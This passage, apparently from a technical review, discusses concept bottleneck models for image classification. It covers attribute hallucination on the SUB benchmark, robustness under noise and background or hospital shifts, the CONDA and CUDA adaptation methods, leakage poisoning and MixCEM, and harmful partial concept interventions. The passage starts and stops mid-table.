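| SigLIP 2 | 40.0% | 76.6% |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8% | 77.6% |

All these models chose the new attribute far more often than chance, so they clearly detect the change to some extent. But they also chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as chance. Bader and colleagues call this a form of hallucination, in which the model reports the attribute typical of that bird.

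CLIP's errors matter most for designs such as LaBo that use its similarities directly as concept scores. But none of the bottlenecks tested on SUB so far got its concept labels from a VLM, so the benchmark doesn't show how far such a bottleneck would inherit these errors. SUB also can't score InternVL fairly, because the filter removed the pictures that InternVL got wrong.

### Objections to the pictures and the choice of attributes

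Generated images may contain subtle artefacts that confuse a network but not a person. SUB's images differ from CUB's both in being generated and in showing new combinations, so comparing the two datasets can't rule this out. When Bader and colleagues chose the 33 species, they used FLUX to generate 20 unmodified birds of each, and a classifier trained on CUB photographs identified every one correctly. This is some evidence against a large effect, but measuring concept accuracy on unmodified generated birds would be a better control.

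*SABRE* (2026) includes a real-image control for a different task, counting. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a generative VLM, counted correctly in 26 of 100 generated images with modified attributes and in 6 of 20 real ones. The rates are similar, but 20 images are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

SUB also lacks a picture of each bird before the change, so researchers can't measure how much a concept score moves when only one feature changes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out this problem and introduces synCUB, which pairs each edited bird with the original in the same pose and against the same background.

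Some of SUB's birds also differ from their species in more than the chosen attribute. For six of the 33 species, the volunteers recognised the intended bird in at most half of the pictures they checked. This has little effect on S+, because the new attribute is still visible, but it makes it harder to claim that a detector inferred the attributes from that species.

The bottleneck results also cover only 17 attributes, because the other 15 are not among the 112 that bottlenecks usually train on. Ngo and colleagues used 29 of SUB's attributes and found an even lower S+ for their whole-image detector, so the failure isn't limited to those 17. Still, most of SUB's attributes are colours, and all of them are attributes that FLUX could draw and InternVL could identify. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about bill shapes or about subtle markings that people also find difficult.

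### Evidence from other images

Tests on real photographs also suggest that detectors rely on the wrong parts of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and measured how much a CEM's score for the concept fell. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

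They also built a detector that scores each concept from a single small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. With species-wide labels, the patch was near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The detector often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With labels for each photograph, the patch was near the correct part 59% of the time for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

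Ngo and colleagues removed the difference between real and generated images by using FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds assembled from five interchangeable parts. The same program draws the training and test images, and every version of a part appears in training, so only the combinations are new. A joint bottleneck identified each part with 94% to 99% accuracy on familiar combinations. On new ones, its accuracy fell to 26% for tails and 72% for beaks. The accuracy of detectors given only a crop of each part stayed at 98% or above.

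These mistakes led to wrong final answers. Ngo and colleagues gave both systems the correct table of parts for every class, and each system named a class only when the parts it reported matched exactly one class. On new combinations, the joint bottleneck's answers were wrong 93.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the system using crops. Cropping requires a separate model to find each part, and it lowered accuracy on familiar classes from 69.6% to 60.5%.

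On photographs of traffic signs, separate crops helped much less. When a familiar symbol appeared in an unfamiliar type of sign, a joint bottleneck's accuracy on the symbol fell from 98% to 30%. Of the wrong symbols it predicted, 84% had appeared in that type of sign in training, whereas Ngo and colleagues would expect 18% based on how common each symbol is. Predicting the symbol from a separate crop of the sign's centre reduced this share to 32%, but accuracy rose only to 38%. Many of the remaining errors involved symbols that were rare in training.

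## Bottlenecks under noise, new backgrounds and new hospitals

A bottleneck built on CLIP gets all its information from CLIP's features. Supporters hope that the concept layer will keep concepts such as a red beak and discard camera noise, making the bottleneck more robust than a linear probe on the same features. Choi and colleagues tested this with three bottlenecks on five datasets. They also proposed CONDA (Concept-based Dynamic Adaptation), which adjusts a trained bottleneck to new images without labels.

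### Three ways to fail

Choi and colleagues define failure by comparing distributions before and after a shift. Camera noise leaves the scene unchanged, so neither the concept scores nor the predicted labels should change on average. If the scores change, the concept encoder has failed. The label predictor may then fail too, because it learned its weights from clean scores.

Changing the label predictor's weights cannot help if the concept list is incomplete. Suppose a list for telling waterbirds from landbirds contains only "water", "grass" and "forest". In training, a high score for water goes with waterbirds, but in the test it goes with landbirds. The same scores then need opposite labels in training and in the test, so no single label predictor can get both right.

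Choi and colleagues call a concept list complete if some label predictor produces the same distribution of predictions before and after the shift. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because a predictor that always outputs "landbird" satisfies it with any list. The definition also needs to require accuracy.

### Results before adaptation

The noise tests use CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, which apply 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the small CIFAR pictures. In Waterbirds, all the training landbirds appear on land and all the training waterbirds on water, while the test pictures reverse the pairing. MetaShift involves telling cats from dogs. The training cats appear with sofas or beds and the training dogs with benches or bikes, while all the test animals appear with shelves. Camelyon17 contains microscope slides of lymph nodes, with or without cancer. Three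 hospitals supplied the training slides and another supplied the test slides.

The features come from CLIP, except on Camelyon17, where they come from BioMedCLIP, a similar model trained on medical images and text. For CIFAR, Choi and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained to resist small adversarial changes to an image.

They built a post-hoc CBM, a label-free CBM and a third model based on a 2020 design by Yeh and colleagues. That design learns whatever concept vectors give the highest accuracy, so its concepts have no names. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on data like its training data, then on the shifted data.

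| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2 → 66.7 | 93.3 → 84.1 | 92.6 → 82.6 | 95.2 → 81.2 | 96.3 → 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 → 51.9 | 66.7 → 55.3 | 66.0 → 51.5 | 68.4 → 52.2 | 83.9 → 72.3 |
| Waterbirds | 82.6 → 61.1 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.8 → 32.0 | 98.8 → 46.2 | 98.8 → 45.0 |
| MetaShift | 95.7 → 94.7 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 97.9 → 84.5 | 98.0 → 83.7 | 97.2 → 90.5 |
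| Camelyon17 | 77.7 → 84.6 | 92.1 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 | 94.2 → 91.8 | 97.0 → 95.0 |

Under fairly mild noise (level two of five), the two bottlenecks with named concepts lost 10 to 16 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the probe. Choi and colleagues avoided level five because CLIP's own predictions became too poor for the adaptation method to use.

On Waterbirds, all three bottlenecks did worse than chance. The post-hoc CBM scored 32.0%, which means it usually followed the background to the wrong answer. Its concepts covered nature scenes, colours and textures but no parts of a bird, so this result is stronger evidence about that concept list than about bottlenecks in general. Zero-shot CLIP also lost about 22 points, although it had never trained on the misleading pairs, so CLIP itself probably links the word "waterbird" with water.

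MetaShift is the most favourable test for the bottlenecks. All three beat the probe, perhaps because neither animal appeared with shelves in the training pictures, so shelves were not associated with the wrong animal. However, the post-hoc CBM's four-point lead amounts to about 22 of the 541 test pictures, and zero-shot CLIP did better than any bottleneck.

The new hospital in Camelyon17 was no harder than the old ones for zero-shot prediction, the probe or the post-hoc CBM. It became harder when Choi and colleagues replaced BioMedCLIP with MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays. The probe then fell from 79.9% to 68.4% at the new hospital, the post-hoc CBM from 76.9% to 67.4%, and the label-free CBM from 79.2% to 66.3%. Robustness to the new hospital therefore depended mainly on the features, and a concept layer didn't make up for poor features.

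The probes may also be weaker than they should be. As shown earlier, a linear probe can represent every classifier that a linear bottleneck can. Yet the learned-concept model beat the probe by 17 points on clean CIFAR-100, so either the probe was poorly trained or that bottleneck had a non-linear part. Small differences between a bottleneck and the probe are therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

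Choi and colleagues also report "worst-group accuracy", but they compute it as the accuracy on the worst class. The two are the same on the reversed Waterbirds pictures, where each class has only one kind of background. On those pictures, the post-hoc CBM scored 27.8%, the probe 44.7% and zero-shot CLIP 42.5%. On the other datasets, worst-class accuracy can't be used to detect a failure on a subgroup within a class, such as one kind of patient.

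### Adapting to unlabelled images

CONDA goes through the test images in batches, 32 at a time on Waterbirds. It adjusts the bottleneck to each batch, predicts that batch's labels and carries the adjusted model over to the next batch. CLIP stays fixed. The method needs the mean and covariance of each class's concept scores in training, but not the training images.

CONDA starts adaptation by giving each test image a pseudo-label, or provisional label. This is either the zero-shot prediction or the linear probe's, whichever is more confident. It doesn't use the bottleneck's own predictions because the shift may have made them unreliable.

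The next step, concept-score alignment, changes only the concept matrix C. Let v = Cφ(x) be an image's concept scores, and let μ_y and Σ_y be the mean and covariance for class y in training. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to the class is

D(x, y) = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y)

It measures how far the scores are from the class average, relative to the usual spread within the class. With a single concept, a score 0.3 below the average gives a distance of 9 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 1 if it is 0.3. CONDA adjusts C to reduce

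log [D(x, ŷ) / average of D(x, y) over the other classes] + λ‖C − C_s‖²

where ŷ is the pseudo-label and C_s is the original concept matrix. The first term pulls the scores towards the typical scores for the pseudo-label and away from those of other classes. The second keeps the concepts close to their original directions.

CONDA then holds C fixed and refits the label predictor to the pseudo-labels, with a penalty that keeps its weights sparse. Finally, it adds a few new concept vectors, usually five, with their own weights:

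f(x) = WCφ(x) + b + W̃C̃φ(x) + b̃

The rows of C̃ start as random vectors, and training adjusts them to fit the pseudo-labels. One term in the objective penalises new vectors that duplicate existing concepts or one another. Another rewards each new vector for pointing towards a group of similar test images, to make it more likely to match a single recognisable concept.

The step that helps most depends on the shift. Alignment helps most on noisy images and at the new hospital, and on noisy images it did better alone than with the other steps. On new backgrounds, alignment has little effect, and refitting the label predictor alone does as well as the full method or better. This fits the three failure modes, since noise disturbs the scores while a new background changes how they relate to the label.

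When alignment was used alone on Waterbirds with λ below 1, so that the concept vectors could move freely, accuracy on the worst class fell almost to zero. The added concepts contribute less than the other steps. They raised average accuracy from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on three kinds of noise in CIFAR10-C.

### Borrowed robustness

The pseudo-labels come from the same two models that serve as baselines, so an adapted bottleneck may learn to copy them. The next table gives accuracy on the shifted data before and after adaptation, along with the accuracy of the better baseline.

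| Dataset | Better baseline | Post-hoc CBM | Label-free CBM | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| CIFAR100-C | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |

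In all 15 cases, adaptation moved the bottleneck's accuracy closer to that of the better baseline, which helped weaker bottlenecks and hurt stronger ones. On Waterbirds, the largest gap between the three bottlenecks fell from 14 points to two. Copying explains this pattern well.

It may not be the whole explanation. The label-free CBM scored 1.6 points above zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds, and the learned-concept model stayed far above both baselines on CIFAR100-C. But combining two models can produce pseudo-labels more accurate than either model alone. A fairer comparison would be with the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, which the main results omit.

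Choi and colleagues also gave CONDA the true test labels, as an upper bound. The post-hoc CBM then reached 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CIFAR100-C, the latter far above the 66.0% that the same design scored on clean CIFAR-100 images. CONDA predicts each batch just after fitting the model to that batch's labels, so with true labels it largely reproduces the labels it was given. The experiment therefore shows how closely an adapted bottleneck can fit its pseudo-labels, not how accurate it could be on images it hasn't adapted to.

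Poor pseudo-labels can greatly reduce a bottleneck's accuracy. In a MetaShift test with the heaviest noise, the post-hoc CBM started at 89.0%, ahead of the probe at 83.5% and zero-shot CLIP at 70.5%. Alignment and refitting lowered it to 67.6%, because they trained it to match the predictions of these two less robust baselines. However, the CBM's 89.0% under heavy noise is higher than its 84.5% on the clean shelf pictures, so the two tests probably used different images.

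In *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran CONDA on several datasets. On two-class Waterbirds, it raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 53.1% to 70.2%. When they relabelled the same pictures with the 200 CUB species, it lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 0.8%. Zero-shot accuracy on the species was only 1.9%, which is suspiciously low for CLIP, since Zhang and colleagues measured 55.4% on ordinary CUB photographs. The rerun is therefore better evidence of what CONDA does with bad pseudo-labels than of how it normally performs. But bad zero-shot predictions don't explain every failure. On one skin-disease test, zero-shot accuracy was 69.8%, yet CONDA lowered the post-hoc CBM's accuracy from 72.1% to 13.1%.

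### What the adapted explanations mean

Before adaptation on Waterbirds, the post-hoc CBM used land concepts as evidence for "landbird" and water concepts as evidence for "waterbird". After adaptation, land concepts also counted as evidence for "waterbird". The model still relies on the background, though Choi and colleagues see the change as a successful adjustment to the new data and compare it to a person correcting the model. A person would more likely delete the background concepts than teach the model that land suggests a waterbird.

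Choi and colleagues also tried to name the five added concepts. They collected candidate phrases from ConceptNet and the existing concept list, and used CLIP to score how similar each phrase was to every test image. They then scored every test image with each new concept vector. For each vector, they chose the phrase whose scores had the highest cosine similarity to the vector's scores, and accepted it if that similarity was above 0.8. Three of the five concepts got the bird-related names "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

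The 0.8 threshold can be very easy to pass, because the formula doesn't subtract the average score. Suppose a phrase scores 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28 on three images and a concept vector scores 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22. The two sets of scores rank the images in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

CLIP's scores also don't reliably indicate whether a concept is present in an image. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares images of the same class with and without a given concept. It reports failure rates of 40% to 50%, with CLIP often giving higher scores to the images without the concept.

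We also can't tell from the names how the new concepts help to classify the birds. Landbirds and waterbirds all have feathers, wings and beaks, so a score that only recorded whether a beak was present would not distinguish them. If these vectors improve accuracy, they must carry other information, such as the beak's shape or something about the background.

Adding more concepts also made them harder to name. On Waterbirds, Choi and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with five new concepts, but the similarity between concepts and their names was highest with four.

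### Heavier corruption

Zhang and colleagues tested three bottlenecks without adaptation, all using the same CLIP image encoder. One, DCBM, gets its concepts by clustering small crops of the training images. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean images and under ten kinds of corruption at level three of five.

| Model | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 41.0 |
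| Linear probe | 79.7 → 56.7 | 81.4 → 59.1 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5 → 53.2 | 75.1 → 39.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0 → 49.7 | 77.7 → 50.8 |
| DCBM | 69.8 → 45.1 | 75.8 → 35.1 |

The probe beat every bottleneck on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet, the bottlenecks lost about as much accuracy as the probe, but on CUB they lost 27 to 41 points while the probe lost 22.

The explanations changed even more than the labels. At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images on average, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because a list of thousands of concepts contains many near-synonyms, and a switch between two of them counts as a change. But the top five also changed, keeping fewer than two of its original concepts on average.

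CLIP's image vectors changed less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to their clean versions. The concept scores changed more partly because these bottlenecks divide each score by its usual spread, which can be tiny. In DCBM, corrupting one photograph of a cockatoo lowered the top concept's score by only 0.00008. Rescaling turned this into a drop from 4.4 to 1.6, which helped change the answer to "American egret".

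Some concepts are much more stable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed when they corrupted the training images. They then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the label predictor on clean images. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped. These gains are too small to close the gap to the probe, but unlike CONDA's, they don't come from copying another model's predictions.

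### Training for a new background

Xu and colleagues also built their own method, CUDA, which uses unlabelled images from the new setting during training. It starts from a theoretical limit on a bottleneck's error after a shift, for tasks with two classes:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + η + R · E‖ĉ − c‖

Here ε_T is the error on the new data, ε_S is the error on the training data when the model uses the true concepts, and d measures how much the concept representations differ between the two settings. The last term is the average error of the predicted concepts on the training data, multiplied by a constant R. The term η is the lowest combined error that any single label predictor can achieve on both settings. An incomplete concept list makes η large, and making the concept scores similar across the two settings does not fix this.

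CUDA reduces d by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell from the concept representation whether an image comes from the training data or the new data, while the concept encoder learns to make this difficult. The loss doesn't reward the encoder for confusing the discriminator beyond a set threshold, because concepts can be more common in one setting than in the other. For example, if 19% of the training birds are mainly brown but 17% of the new ones are, forcing the two shares to match would create errors.

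On two-class Waterbirds, an ordinary bottleneck trained on CUB's crowd-sourced attribute labels reached 74.8% accuracy without adaptation, compared with 53.1% for the post-hoc CBM. The models differ in other ways, but the result fits the view that a bottleneck needs concepts describing the bird. CUDA raised accuracy to 92.9%, while concept accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.6%, so better attribute recognition probably doesn't explain most of the gain. CUDA represents each concept as a vector, which can carry more information about the label than a single score.

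Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, tried to separate the bird from its background inside the model. Their system uses CLIP to choose concepts that fit the image, Grounding DINO to locate them and a segmentation model to cut out the matching regions. It then scores the concepts in each region separately. The class score is a sum over regions, Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is region i's evidence for the class and αᵢ is a learned attention weight. A reader can therefore see how much of the score came from the bird and how much from the background. This doesn't prevent the system from relying on the background, since it can still give those regions a high weight.

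Eisenberg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy in the usual sense, as the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Their model reached 72.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 65.1% for the best of the other bottlenecks they tested. These figures aren't comparable with Choi and colleagues' results because the original Waterbirds training set includes some birds on the "wrong" background. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy can score higher, though without explaining their predictions in terms of concepts.

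## Correcting concepts when the image has shifted

CONDA and CUDA adjust the model to the new images. A person can instead correct the concepts, as a radiologist might when an X-ray is noisy but still readable. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with complete and incomplete concept lists. On noisy images, corrections often helped much less for the designs that coped best with incomplete lists.

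### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made an incomplete list of concepts for CUB by randomly keeping seven of its 28 groups of attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, which left 22 of the usual 112 concepts. For AwA2, the dataset of animal photographs, they kept 9 of 85. The table shows accuracy on clean photographs. The plain bottleneck is the joint design from 2020, and MixCEM is a new design proposed in the study.

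| Model | 112 bird concepts | 22 bird concepts | 9 animal concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 75.8% |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 71.8% | 70.7% | 89.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 88.7% |

The plain bottleneck and the post-hoc CBM lost 14 to 20 percentage points when most of the bird concepts were missing. The other concept-based models lost only one or two, because they have another source of information about the image. The hybrid post-hoc CBM passes this information through a second layer that bypasses the concepts, while the concept embedding model (CEM) stores it in the concepts.

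For each concept i, a CEM computes two vectors from the image x: cᵢ⁺(x), which represents the concept as present, and cᵢ⁻(x), which represents it as absent. It also estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and uses it to mix the two vectors:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) cᵢ⁻(x)

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. In the bird experiments, each vector had 16 numbers, so with 22 concepts the predictor received 352 numbers instead of the 22 that a plain bottleneck would pass on. The vector for "red breast" can therefore also encode the bird's shape, or anything else that helps identify the species.

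A person corrects a concept by setting p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random corrections of about a quarter of the concepts so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

### How leakage poisoning works

The main test used "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to 10% of an image's colour values to the minimum or maximum. Before any corrections, this noise reduced the plain bottleneck's accuracy on CUB from 71.0% to 14.4%. The next table shows accuracy after a program corrected every concept.

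| Dataset and model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, plain bottleneck | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CUB, post-hoc CBM | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| CUB, hybrid post-hoc CBM | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, plain bottleneck | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, CEM | 90.6% | 75.3% |

Once every concept is corrected, a plain bottleneck contains only zeros and ones. Its label predictor receives the same numbers for a clean photograph and a noisy version of it, so it is equally accurate on both. In a CEM, the correction selects one of two vectors, but the network computed both from the noisy image. The extra information in these vectors, which helped on clean images, is now corrupted, and correcting the concepts cannot repair it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

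The two post-hoc models give the clearest comparison because they differ mainly in the bypass. When every concept was corrected, the bypass raised the score by about 5 points on clean photographs but lowered it by more than 33 on noisy ones.

These models all build on ResNet image networks, and none is a VLM. The concept labels come from people except on CIFAR-10, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used CLIP to score the images against 143 phrases and labelled each concept as present in the highest-scoring half. A "correction" on CIFAR-10 therefore restores a CLIP-derived label, which may not match what a person would see. A VLM-supervised bottleneck with a bypass should have the same weakness, because its bypass also carries features of the noisy image, but the study did not test one.

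### Two aims in conflict

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between two aims. Completeness-agnosticism means that a model's accuracy should not depend on which concepts happen to be on the list. Bounded intervenability means that corrections should always be worth at least as much as the information they contain. If a person corrects a set S of concepts to their true values c_S, then on any test images the model should satisfy

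accuracy after correcting S ≥ E[P(y | c_S)]

The right-hand side is the average probability of the true label y, given only the corrected concepts. A model that falls below this average would do better using the corrections without the image.

To work with an incomplete concept list, a completeness-agnostic model must take information directly from the image and keep it after a correction. Bounded intervenability requires corrections to work even when that information is corrupt. A plain bottleneck handles corrections well but fails when the list is incomplete. A concept embedding model (CEM) can handle an incomplete list, but corrections work poorly when the information from the image is corrupt.

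To estimate the bound, the researchers trained a small network to predict labels from true concepts, hiding each concept with 25% probability. The network therefore rarely saw examples with only a few known concepts. Its estimate is probably too low in those cases, which makes the bound easier to meet after a few corrections than after many.

### MixCEM step by step

MixCEM is a CEM that can reduce its use of image information when it is uncertain. It splits each concept vector into a global embedding and a residual. The global embeddings c̄ᵢ⁺ and c̄ᵢ⁻ are fixed after training and the same for every image. They represent what "red breast" or "no red breast" generally implies about the label. The residuals rᵢ⁺(x) and rᵢ⁻(x) are linear functions of the image features and carry the leaked information.

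The model first estimates p̂ᵢ from the global embeddings and residuals together. It then adds the two parts, but scales the residual by a gate:

cᵢ⁺ = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x)

and likewise for cᵢ⁻. H is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. At p = 0.95 it is 0.29, so the gate keeps 71% of the residual. The gate keeps 28% at p = 0.8 and only 3% at p = 0.6. MixCEM then mixes cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ as a CEM does and passes the result to a linear label predictor.

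A correction replaces p̂ᵢ with 1 or 0 in the mixing step. The gate has to keep using the model's original estimate, because the corrected value has zero entropy and would let the whole residual through. With the original estimate in the gate, a corrected concept on a noisy image is close to its global embedding, which the noise cannot affect.

The gate relies on the model being less certain about shifted images, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed for noisy images of birds. After training, they use validation images to rescale the model's probabilities so that these better reflect its errors. The validation images come from the same source as the training data, so the probabilities may still be too confident after a shift. If a new background makes the model confidently wrong about a concept, the gate lets most of the residual through.

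Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L_task(y, f(ĉ)) + λ_c · L_concept(c, p̂) + λ_p · L_task(y, f(c̄))

The first two terms are the same as for a joint bottleneck. In the last term, the label predictor f receives only the global embeddings, selected using the true concepts c. This encourages the model to store as much information about the label as it can in these embeddings, which noise cannot affect. It also prepares the model for cases where a person has corrected every concept and the gates have closed.

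Finally, the method randomly sets residuals to zero during training, so the label predictor learns to work without some of them. At test time, the model averages 50 predictions, each made with different residuals removed.

The loss on the global embeddings seems to matter more than the random removal of residuals. On a smaller version of the incomplete bird task, weakening that loss made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. Turning off random removal had little effect on that task, although random removal clearly helped on CelebA.

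### Results with and without corrections

At 5% noise on the incomplete bird task, MixCEM without corrections was 29.7% accurate, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Both were above 74% accurate on clean photographs, so the gate recovers only a small part of the loss. Above 10% noise, MixCEM's advantage without corrections disappeared. On the noisy animal photographs with nine concepts, MixCEM did no better than the CEM (16.7% against 17.4%).

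Corrections make a much larger difference. On those animal photographs, MixCEM's accuracy rose to 45.4% when the program had corrected 40% of the concept groups and to 83.7% when it had corrected all of them. MixCEM's lead reached about 48 points over the CEM and about 41 points over IntCEM, a variant of the CEM with extra training on corrections.

These figures assume a very well-informed person. AwA2 gives every animal of a species the same concept labels, and the nine concepts include "fierce" and "solitary", which a photograph rarely shows. Someone who can supply these values has probably recognised the animal already. The result is good evidence that MixCEM can use correct information on a noisy image, but it doesn't show whether people make useful corrections at all, or how much a person could add by looking at that image.

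MixCEM also did best on blurred, rotated and shrunken images. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models to judge whether the sum of 11 handwritten digits passed a threshold, with the identities of only five digits as concepts. They then replaced the handwriting with photographs of house numbers. After all corrections, MixCEM's area under the ROC curve was about 31 points higher than the CEM's and 7 higher than IntCEM's. The researchers had difficulty training the CEM on this task, so the comparison with IntCEM is more informative.

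Results on new backgrounds were mixed. On TravelingBirds with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM did best, and it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points after all corrections. With the complete list and no corrections, the plain bottleneck was more accurate than MixCEM. The 112 concepts in the complete list already determine the species, so leakage could add little useful information but could still carry information about the background.

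MixCEM has other weaknesses. On clean images, its accuracy was up to about two points below the CEM's. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy fell below the estimated bound, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute to errors in the CLIP-derived labels. Even with every concept corrected, MixCEM was 14 points less accurate on noisy animal photographs than on clean ones. It also depends on experts to correct concepts, which they cannot do if noise hides a concept completely.

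### The dispute over leakage

MixCEM is designed on the assumption that leaked information is useful on familiar images but risky on unfamiliar ones. Parisini and colleagues object to leakage on any image. They argue that a leaky model gives an illusion of interpretability, because it shows sensible concepts while basing its answer on something else. They say that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability, since the label predictor uses the vectors but a user sees only the probabilities.

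A synthetic example from Parisini and colleagues shows how misleading a concept score can be. The example has two concepts, and the label is "yes" if either is present. When training put little weight on concept errors, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept, so a high score could mean that only the other concept was present. Parisini and colleagues also found that their measures of leakage predicted well how models would respond to corrections.

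Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on leakage poisoning, replies that models need some leakage because concept lists are rarely complete. The argument also applies to lists generated by language models and VLMs, since bottleneck models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

The reply defines benign leakage by two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, R the leaked information, Y the label and X the image. Sufficiency requires R to contain everything about the label that the image shows and the concepts miss:

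I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C)

Localisation requires the information about each concept to be stored in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Otherwise, R could contain a second copy of the concept that remains uncorrected.

A model can work towards sufficiency by minimising its label error after all the concepts have been corrected, a loss called L_int. At that point the label predictor sees C and R. The lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is

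H(Y | C,R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y;R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the loss can fall further only if R carries more of the information about Y that C lacks. The derivation assumes that localisation holds and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use its inputs.

Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it is a by-product of minimising L_int, because using the corrected values is simpler than storing a second copy of them elsewhere. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no loss on its concept predictions, overwriting 22 of its internal values with true concepts while minimising L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. Without corrections, the 22 values also ranked images by the matching concepts fairly well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81.

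Another experiment compared how the leaky and strict bird bottlenecks described earlier use their concepts, based on the five largest weights for each species in each model's label predictor. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 shared by two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, they shared only 2.01.

This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the strict one does, but it doesn't show that those concepts account for most of an answer, because many small weights can add up to a large effect. Most of the leaky model's lead in accuracy probably comes from its 500 unnamed units.

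The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and shows that adding L_int fixes several of them. The paper also calls the danger of leakage under distribution shift a legitimate concern. Its experiments use ordinary photographs, so they support the case for leakage on familiar images but do not weaken the evidence for leakage poisoning.

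### When a correct value makes the answer worse

L_int measures errors after someone has corrected every concept. In practice, a person facing dozens of concepts will probably correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens along the way. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the co-authors. They define the harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

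η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections

A positive value means that true information has made the predictions worse.

Correcting a concept can make a prediction worse. Suppose a label predictor adds a concept score to a leaked number, and the correct total for an image is 1. The concept is present, but the model misses it and scores it 0. In training, the model learned to make up for such misses through the leaked number, which is 1 here, so the total is correct. If a person then corrects the concept score to 1, the total becomes 2, because the leaked number is still 1.

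Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting concepts can raise the loss by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. They construct cases where this happens but do not show that such cases are common. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions cannot guarantee useful corrections by themselves, because the result also depends on the label predictor.

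To measure how often correcting concepts does harm on CUB, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts. For each list, they trained three bottlenecks with extra unnamed units and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss rose above its uncorrected level at any point.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Largest harm along the way | Harmful orders | Accuracy without corrections |
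|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard losses | 0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
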